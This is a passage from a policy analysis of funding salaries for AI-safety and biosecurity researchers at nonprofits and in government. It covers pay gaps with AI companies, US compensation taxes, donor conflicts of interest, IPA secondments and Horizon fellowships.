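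Raising a $300,000 nonprofit salary enough to halve the gap would leave a difference of $350,000 a year, which some people would accept in order to work at a nonprofit. Halving the gap is therefore a more sensible target than closing it.

The same $70 million a year could instead fund about 150 more people at AVERI's cost per person. That would be a much better use of the money if 150 suitable people would take the jobs at current pay. If only 20 would, most of the new posts would stay empty, and raising pay could achieve more.

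### What funders give now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker that Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, set up to distribute their fortune. It has directed more than $8 billion to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That averages a little over $600 million a year across all causes. Closing the pay gap for 200 researchers who earn $300,000 would cost almost a quarter of that annual amount.

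The true share may be larger. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used a lower total for Coefficient Giving, which works out at about $4 billion, perhaps because it left out money from other donors or grants not yet paid. On that total, closing the gap would take around 40 per cent of an average year's giving. But Coefficient Giving probably gives more now than it did ten years ago, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot.

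Raising pay in biosecurity would be much cheaper, because fewer people work there and the pay gaps seem smaller. If the roughly 160 people who work full time on the most extreme biological risks all earned $200,000, raising their pay to Vertex's median of $264,000 would cost about $10 million a year. Competing with AI companies for the few who also understand AI models would cost more per person, but funders would not need to do this for the whole field.

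Arms control groups mainly lack funded posts, and the same $10 million would pay the salaries of 66 analysts at $150,000 each.

### How much of the money goes into wages

New money can raise pay without adding many people if few people can do the work. Suppose that funders spend a total of B on N researchers, who all earn w, so B = wN. If the field's labour supply elasticity is e, an increase of b per cent in the budget has these effects, as long as b is small:

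**Rise in pay = b/(1 + e) per cent**

**Rise in staff = eb/(1 + e) per cent**

This uses the same reasoning as the earlier formula for the cost of one more hire, but applies it to the whole field instead of one employer. The table shows what would happen if funders doubled their spending.

| Labour supply elasticity of the field | Rise in staff | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
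| 2.15 (the Mexican estimate) | 60% | 25% |
| 5 | 78% | 12% |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI safety nonprofits. It is probably lower than the Mexican estimate, which came from a single employer. It should rise over time as higher pay leads more students to train for the work.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used household survey data and found that US government research spending had raised scientists' wages significantly, with the largest effects in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay, so a large part of any increase in spending goes to higher wages for existing scientists.

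Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get these raises. This makes it less likely that Goolsbee's result only reflects a general rise in engineers' pay.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If they are 50 per cent too high, the government has to spend $150 million to get the research it expected for $100 million. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more.

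Research funding can raise wages and still produce useful results. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied large changes in the budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. They found that increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. Funding can have this effect as well as raising wages if wages rise soon after the money arrives and the extra research takes years to pay off.

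Safety grants also reach less of the labor market than federal research budgets do. The US government funds so much physics that it can change what physicists earn everywhere. Philanthropic funders are too small to affect what OpenAI pays a machine-learning researcher, but they could easily raise pay for the few hundred people willing and able to do safety research at a nonprofit, who are the people their grantees compete for.

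Rapid growth in funding can also cause trouble when it stops. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then let it stagnate. Universities had expanded their laboratories and taken on more young scientists, who later had to compete for grants when the number of grants was no longer growing. The share of applications that succeeded fell from roughly three in ten to two in ten within a few years. The doubling brought more people into biomedical research, which suggests that junior scientists are easier to add than Goolsbee's results imply. But the later budgets could not support research careers for many of the people who had trained for them.

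Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, described a choice for governments that private funders also face. They can fund higher salaries, which increases demand for researchers, or training, which increases the supply. At the rate Anthropic pays its safety fellows, about $200,000 a year, $140 million would support 700 trainees for a year. The safety field could not supervise that many today, but even 70 would be a large addition to organisations as small as METR and AVERI. Training takes longer than a raise to have an effect, and some of the trainees would end up at AI companies.

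### When grantees bid against each other

When a funder supports several nonprofits that want the same people, a raise at one can lead it to pay for matching raises at the others. Suppose one funder pays for two nonprofits that each employ ten researchers at $300,000 each. One raises salaries to $350,000 to attract staff from the other, which matches the raise to keep them. The funder now pays $1 million a year more for the same 20 researchers.

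This competition does some good if researchers move to jobs where they are more useful, or if the raises stop some of them from joining AI companies. It is also hard to prevent, because US antitrust law generally prohibits employers, including nonprofits, from agreeing on pay or agreeing not to hire each other's staff. A funder can still decide for itself which raises to support. For example, it could pay for a raise when a grantee is about to lose someone to a company but not when it is about to lose them to another grantee, although that would penalise researchers for wanting to stay in nonprofit work.

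High salaries at one nonprofit affect others even if nobody changes jobs. METR publishes its pay ranges, so applicants elsewhere can see that its lowest salary for technical staff was $286,000 in June 2026. A small evaluator that pays $200,000 has to explain the difference, and may lose staff who never considered joining an AI company. If funders pay for a few nonprofits to match company salaries, they may have to support raises at many others or accept that those other nonprofits will get weaker applicants.

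### What US law allows

US law taxes nonprofit pay that is unreasonable or above $1 million. Fisher Phillips' *Do Your Executive Compensation Arrangements Expose Your Tax-Exempt Organization* (2026) explains that insiders owe an excise tax on any pay above what the IRS considers reasonable. The tax starts at 25 per cent. Most researchers have too little influence over their employer to count as insiders, so this tax mainly affects chief executives, other senior leaders and board members.

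Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the pay data a nonprofit's board relies on can include written offers from similar institutions that want to hire the same person. An evaluator whose research director has a written offer from an AI company could use that offer to support a raise, though the IRS might question whether a company worth over $1 trillion is similar to a nonprofit with 35 staff.

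General figures are not enough. In one example in the regulations, a university relies on a national survey of presidents' pay that does not separate institutions by size or location, and the board's decision fails the test. A decision based on news stories about AI researchers' pay would probably fail for the same reason. METR's published salary ranges would be better evidence for another evaluator. This is another way that high pay at one nonprofit makes high pay at others easier to justify.

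The tax on pay above $1 million applies even if the pay is reasonable. The nonprofit owes 21 per cent of whatever an employee earns above that amount from it and any related organisations. The tax covered only a nonprofit's five highest-paid employees until Congress widened it in July 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to any employee in tax years that begin after 2025, according to the IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026). The IRS plans exceptions for some people who do limited work for the nonprofit or whose pay comes from a related organisation that is not tax-exempt.

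A nonprofit that paid 200 researchers exactly $1 million each would owe none of this tax. If it paid half of them $1.2 million and the other half $800,000, it would owe $4.2 million a year. Under the old rule, the tax would have applied to only five of the researchers, and the nonprofit would have owed $210,000.

The tax matters more if company shares rise. Matching a package worth $2.39 million would cost a nonprofit an extra $292,000 in tax per researcher, or about $58 million for all 200. For one of the most sought-after researchers, on $30 million a year, the tax would be about $6 million, nearly as much as AVERI wanted to spend on its whole organisation in a year. The tax therefore does little to stop a nonprofit from halving the pay gap between its staff and mid-level company researchers, but it makes competing for the most expensive people even less realistic.

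### The dispute over high salaries

Effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money will do the most good, has shaped much of AI safety and biosecurity philanthropy. Its funders and organisations have argued for years about how much nonprofits should pay.

Supporters of high pay argue that it saves employees valuable time. At AVERI's rate, an employee who works 2,000 hours a year costs funders about $232 an hour. A $20,000 raise that let a researcher pay for childcare and work 100 more hours would cost $200 an hour, slightly less than hiring someone else for those hours. This is a good argument for paying people enough to live near the office and get help at home, but it does not justify a $350,000 raise, because nobody could work enough extra hours to make up for the cost.

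Higher pay can also widen the range of people who apply. Low salaries are easiest to accept for people who have savings and no children or debts, or who already belong to the movement. Brundage told Kahn that he wanted audit teams to combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities. Many of the accountants and security testers will not share the movement's beliefs about AI, so they have little reason to take a pay cut.

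Recruiting more widely could improve the work. Transformer points out that many people at the nonprofits that monitor AI companies share a worldview with Anthropic's staff. Researchers with the same assumptions are likely to miss the same problems, so an evaluator may benefit from hiring people who do not see the job as a cause and so need a good salary to take it.

Critics worry that high pay attracts people who care less about the mission. According to TechRepublic, Amodei made a similar point about Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff, saying that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to a mission. But the loyalty of staff with valuable shares is weak evidence about people earning $200,000. The field experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda gave mixed results, and none involved salaries like these.

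Donors may also lose trust in a charity that pays its staff several hundred thousand dollars. Effective altruism is especially vulnerable because Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of its largest donors, went to prison for fraud after spending some of his money on private jets and a penthouse in the Bahamas. Paying an evaluator enough to keep them from joining OpenAI is quite different, but a donor who looks at a tax return may see only the amount. The risk is greatest for nonprofits that depend on many small gifts, since a large funder with its own research staff can compare the salary with what the person could earn elsewhere.

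Higher salaries can also make a nonprofit more dependent on one funder. Suppose a nonprofit with 20 staff on $150,000 gets $1 million a year from each of three donors. Losing any one of them would cut its budget by a third. Doubling salaries would add $3 million a year to its costs. If a single new funder covered the whole increase, it would pay half of all salaries, and if it left, the nonprofit would have to lay off ten people or return everyone to the old pay.

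When Bankman-Fried's Future Fund collapsed in 2022, many organisations connected with effective altruism lost grants it had promised them. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it provided a large share of AI safety funding and urged others to fund the field too.

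The dispute is partly about different sizes of raise. The argument that higher pay saves time and widens recruitment is convincing up to a comfortable professional salary, which METR and probably AVERI already pay. Above that level, higher pay mainly helps the nonprofit compete for people with company offers, and the risks to donor trust and financial stability keep growing. A nonprofit can limit these risks by offering very high pay only for a few jobs, such as research managers, or by paying part of it as a temporary supplement that it can stop if funding falls.

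### Company shares as a source of donations

The rise in AI companies' share prices has made safety researchers more expensive to hire, but it has also made some of the companies' employees rich enough to fund nonprofit research. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. KSL valued the pledge at $112 billion based on the listing price, about three times Transformer's estimate in March.

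About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company adds its own shares to those they pledge, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The staff and company figures below come from UA.News' account of TechCrunch's estimates.

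| Source of money | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders |
| Staff pledges | About $23 billion | The employees who made them |
| Anthropic's matching shares | About $53 billion | Follows the staff pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Anthropic |

If employees donated 5 per cent of the $23 billion each year, they would give $1.15 billion, about eight times the cost of closing the pay gap for 200 nonprofit researchers earning $300,000.

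But only some of the money will go to safety. Donors connected with effective altruism also support global health and animal welfare, and the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The founders' pledges are not binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Others may put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose the charities later.

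Kumar Garg, who runs the grantmaker Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that spending charitable money is hard and does not happen automatically. A safety nonprofit that raised salaries now because it expected these gifts could run out of cash before they arrived.

When Anthropic's shares rise, its job offers become harder for nonprofits to match, but donors who hold its shares also have more to give. A fall in the share price may reduce donations, but it also narrows the pay gap. This link protects a nonprofit only if donors respond fairly quickly, and it does not help with salaries the nonprofit has already promised.

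### When donors work for the company under review

An evaluator that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason not to upset them. The donors may also hold shares that would lose value after a damaging report. Even if it never alters a finding, the evaluator might choose a less awkward question to study or soften its summary without being asked.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. An evaluator could avoid holding a direct stake by selling donated shares immediately, but it would still depend on future gifts from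 people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares.

Nonprofits have different rules on accepting money from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that in practice it is usually much stricter, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, three AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published policies on gifts from AI company employees.

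AVERI accepts donations from current and former AI company employees who are not executives. Brundage says no donor provides most of its funding, and he told Kahn that these employees want more accountability. Some of them probably do, since people who have seen a company's weaknesses may want outsiders to find them. Brundage has an interest in defending his donors, but the example shows that not all company staff want lenient auditors.

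The conflict is also weaker at AVERI than it would be at an evaluator, because AVERI is a think tank that mostly studies how audits should work. But it plans some pilot audits, and its staff helped write an early standard for evaluators. A standard that was too lenient on AI companies would affect every audit that used it, so AVERI's independence from its donors' employers still matters.

If METR turned away $5 million a year in gifts from AI company staff and could not replace it, it would have to do without 12 researchers at its middle salary. Its reports might then be less thorough, even though nobody could question their independence. Whether to accept such gifts should therefore depend on what other funding is available. METR raised $71 million in six months, so it can adopt strict rules, but a small evaluator with no other large donor may have to choose between accepting a conflict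 of interest and closing.

Employees can instead give through a grantmaker that chooses the recipients. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation all offer this service. An evaluator would then have less reason to worry about any one employee's reaction, especially if the grant lasted several years and the donors could not withdraw it.

This does not entirely separate the evaluator from the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The arrangement also gives a few grantmakers even more influence over which safety organisations survive and what they can pay.

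## How private money can support government posts

Federal law makes it a crime for most US government officials to accept a salary top-up from a private source, and for anyone to pay one. Foundations can instead support experts, such as AI evaluators or virologists, who work in government while a nonprofit or university still employs them. Experts who come from a nonprofit can avoid a pay cut under this arrangement, but most of the pay gap with AI companies remains. Critics also say the arrangement gives donors influence over policy.

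### The ban on topping up salaries

Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars employees of the executive branch, independent agencies and the District of Columbia from taking any addition to their salary for government work from a private source. If a foundation topped up a federal AI evaluator's salary by $100,000 a year, both would break the law, even if the foundation wanted nothing in return. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offence is wilful.

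Some of the exceptions could help safety experts. State and local governments may contribute to a federal salary. Officials may stay in a former employer's pension or stock plan, although owning shares in an AI company would normally stop them from working on matters that affect the company's value. A company may keep paying an employee it assigns to an agency, but only under one exchange programme set out in federal law.

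The ban does not cover unpaid officials or "special government employees", who are temporary advisers that generally work no more than 130 days a year. A foundation could therefore pay a virologist who advises the health department part time, but not one who works there full time on a government salary.

In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 209 does not apply to a severance payment made before someone joins the government, even if it is meant to encourage them to join. A nonprofit could therefore give a departing researcher $200,000, worth $100,000 a year over a two-year federal job. But it could not use such payments to keep people already in government. For two years, ethics rules can also bar someone who receives a large severance payment from handling their former employer's affairs.

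### Assignments from nonprofits and universities

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows a form of secondment, a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while another still employs them. The nonprofit or university usually remains the employer, and the agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Cusick (2006), who then ran the federal ethics office, wrote in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that applying the salary ban to these postings would contradict the Act, which specifically allows the sending organisation to pay.

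A federal agency must certify that the nonprofit is eligible. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006), which contains the current rules, requires that one of the nonprofit's main functions be to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. METR or AVERI would have to show that it meets this description, and an AI company could not qualify.

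The researcher must have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. The researcher, the nonprofit and the agency then sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by another two. The assignment ends automatically if the researcher stops working for the nonprofit, so someone who resigns to join the government cannot use this route.

Almost all assignees come on a "detail", so they stay on their employer's payroll. If the agency gives them project-specific duties rather than an established federal post, they keep their existing salary even if it exceeds the federal cap. They can lead a project but cannot formally appraise or discipline federal staff. OPM also tells agencies not to offer them permanent jobs, so the programme is a poor way to fill a lasting shortage of managers.

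Assignees must follow most federal ethics rules. Without a waiver, a METR employee assigned to the US centre for AI safety could not recommend METR for a contract. Assignees who own shares in an AI company would have to get a waiver, stay out of matters affecting the company or sell the shares. According to Cusick, assignees with a federal appointment who sell can get a certificate of divestiture, which lets them postpone capital gains tax, but those on detail cannot. A former Anthropic employee with large gains might therefore be better off with an appointment, despite the lower salary.

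Agencies have used the programme for very senior jobs. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that President Biden's national AI director and the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division were both assignees. In 2022 assignees filled nearly one in eight posts at the National Science Foundation, which funds research.

The foundation has since cut back. It planned to reduce its temporary workforce, which includes assignees, from 368 people to about 70, FedScoop reported. It intended to keep roles that support the administration's priorities, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear energy. Assignees can no longer hold its senior executive posts, according to Government Executive (2025). These cuts show that an agency can easily end such arrangements, even when a donor is willing to pay.

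### Pay on a two-year assignment

A researcher at a safety nonprofit earns $300,000 and could earn $1 million in total compensation at OpenAI. An ordinary federal job at the General Schedule cap would pay $197,200. If the researcher goes on a two-year detail instead, the agency could reimburse the nonprofit $197,200 and a foundation could cover the rest of the salary. The last column shows the same arrangement for a METR researcher on $394,000. The figures exclude benefits.

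| Per year | Ordinary federal job | Detail from a nonprofit paying $300,000 | Detail from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays | $197,200 | $197,200 | $197,200 |
| Foundation pays | $0 | $102,800 | $196,800 |
| Researcher's salary | $197,200 | $300,000 | $394,000 |
| Gap to OpenAI | $802,800 | $700,000 | $606,000 |

For the first researcher, the foundation would spend $205,600 over two years and close about 13 per cent of the pay gap between the federal job and OpenAI. For the METR researcher, it would spend $393,600 and close about a quarter of the gap. If the agency paid nothing, the foundation would have to cover the whole salary, which would be $600,000 over two years for the first researcher.

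The arrangement spares both researchers a pay cut, which may be enough for someone who has already turned down a company job. It offers much less to someone still at OpenAI, who would first have to join the nonprofit and work there for 90 days. The nonprofit could not safely attract that person by raising the salary to $1 million for the assignment. Pay during such an assignment is supposed to reflect the person's ordinary job, so a raise for working in government would look like the top-up that section 209 prohibits.

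The nonprofit also loses the researcher for two years and should keep a comparable job open. If only four of its staff can lead research, sending one to Washington could reduce its capacity to supervise by a quarter.

### Horizon and other fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, recruits experts, trains them in policy and helps them find a host in government or at a think tank. It funds them for one or two years to work on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, according to a 2026 call for applications published by Rutgers. Nuclear policy is not one of its main fields.

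Horizon pays junior fellows $78,000, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). GS-15 specialists in Washington start at $169,279. They earn more than ordinary fellows and about as much as senior fellows on the minimum. Horizon's money pays for extra posts rather than higher salaries. A fellowship may suit an engineer or biologist who wants to move into policy, but its pay will not match an offer from an AI company.

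The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. An ordinary fellow's salary and benefits cost $294,000 over two years, so $10 million would pay for about 34 fellows, excluding Horizon's own costs.

An early evaluation, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. These roles can include think tank jobs, so the share who stayed in government may be much lower. Founders Pledge also cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers.

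Horizon also helps people who have not yet found a policy job. Its Career Accelerator, launched in April 2025, offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people pursuing work in AI policy. By early 2026 it had approved 15 grants, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a much older programme, which has placed several thousand scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies since 1973, usually for a year at a time. It accepts people from all the sciences, so it can bring physicists into nuclear policy as well as biologists into biosecurity. Scientific societies pay for many of the fellows in Congress, but agencies generally pay for the fellows they host, so for agency posts the programme is mainly a way to recruit experts with public money.

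### Secondments in the UK and the EU

UK government departments can bring in staff on secondment from universities, charities and companies. The home employer normally keeps paying the salary, and the department may reimburse the employer. A researcher seconded to the AI Security Institute could therefore earn more than the £145,000 it pays its top specialists, if the home employer covered the difference. The institute's technical allowance does not depend on an outside employer.

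A secondee from an AI company might still own its shares and could return to work there afterwards, which would be a serious conflict of interest for someone testing the company's models. A secondee from a university or nonprofit would be easier to accept, but their home employer would need a donor or the department to pay for a replacement.

The European Commission takes on "seconded national experts", who stay on their home employer's payroll and usually receive a daily allowance from the Commission. Secondments normally last up to four years. Most experts come from national governments, but the Commission can make exceptions for employers such as universities and nonprofit research bodies.

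Secondment could help the European AI Office work around its rigid pay scales, because the home employer sets the salary. A specialist from a well-paying research institute could keep that salary in Brussels, while one from a ministry that pays poorly would add only the allowance to a low salary. A foundation could support a university that seconds someone, but it could not count on placing a researcher from a small safety nonprofit.

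### The dispute over Horizon's donors

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing licences for AI developers, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

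Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It also had links to the companies that new laws would regulate. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals.

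Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller developers. Politico noted that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which weakens the idea that fellows who supported licensing would be serving Anthropic.

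The reply about screening was less convincing, because an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Horizon's website named its fellows and where they worked, so Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, overstated the secrecy by summarising Politico's findings as covert influence. Politico gave no example of a fellow changing a bill at a donor's request. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that he made the policy decisions and that senior staff supervised his fellow. Under Horizon's 2026 terms, as Opportunity Desk published them, the host alone supervises and directs fellows' work.

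Donors can still influence policy without giving instructions. By paying for AI and biosecurity fellows, they give those subjects more staff time than others that Congress might consider equally urgent. Because Horizon selects the applicants, it also affects which experts an office can choose from. But Zwetsloot pointed out that offices without their own experts would have to rely more on company lobbyists. He hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would eventually become unnecessary.

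Stretton's rule would prevent the conflict but defeat the purpose of the fellowship, since an AI fellow could not work on AI policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows. Disclosure would take little effort and let offices keep their fellows. Federal agencies have a similar gap in disclosure. According to Cusick, assignees with project-specific duties generally do not have to file public financial reports, although some must file confidential ones.

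Politico said the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. But the regulation's definition of a federal agency does not name congressional offices or committees, and the salary ban does not cover Congress either. Stronger disclosure for congressional fellows would therefore have to come mainly from Congress's own rules.

Horizon now has more donors. Tax filings for 2022 to 2024 record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings may not show who originally gave the money.

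Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, but it accepts gifts from individuals. That policy would not necessarily exclude AI company employees, who will soon have far more to give. Moving Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake to a nonprofit reduces their personal financial interest in the company's success but does not change their views on AI policy.

### Changing public pay instead

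Funders could also support research and advocacy for permanent special pay authority, so that agencies could pay experts more from public budgets. Unlike assignees, permanent staff can manage others and stay beyond four years. They also do not depend on a donor or an outside employer.

At $102,800 per researcher per year, $3 million would top up pay for about 29 years of assignments. The same money might instead fund a campaign to let agencies raise the pay of 50 specialists by that amount for ten years. If the campaign succeeded and agencies used the new power, the raises would support 500 years of work and cost the public about $51 million. Ignoring the delay, the campaign would support more work on average if its chance of success were above about 6 per cent, or about 12 per cent if there were only a 50 per cent chance that agencies would use the power.

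These numbers are invented, but there is a real risk that agencies will not use a new power. The health department left its power to pay some senior scientists $400,000 unused for years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used only the bonuses in the ADVANCE Act. Special pay can also become routine, as it did under Title 42, which covered thousands of health posts by 2010.

Cui and colleagues think permanent reform would be better than temporary assignments but is unlikely because majorities in Congress are narrow. They defend assignments because the alternative may be no expert at all. Assignments can also start much sooner than a new law could take effect. But an agency that gets experts partly at a donor's expense may have less reason to ask Congress for money to employ its own.

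US tax law heavily penalises private foundations for paying for lobbying on specific legislation, but they can fund nonpartisan research. Other charities can do some lobbying themselves.

Without any new law, a foundation could fund reliable surveys of the pay that AI companies, biotechnology firms and reactor developers offer. Agencies could use these surveys when requesting critical position pay. If OPM approved $253,100 for a researcher who would otherwise earn $197,200, the government would pay the full $55,900 difference each year, which is about half the foundation's contribution in the example above.
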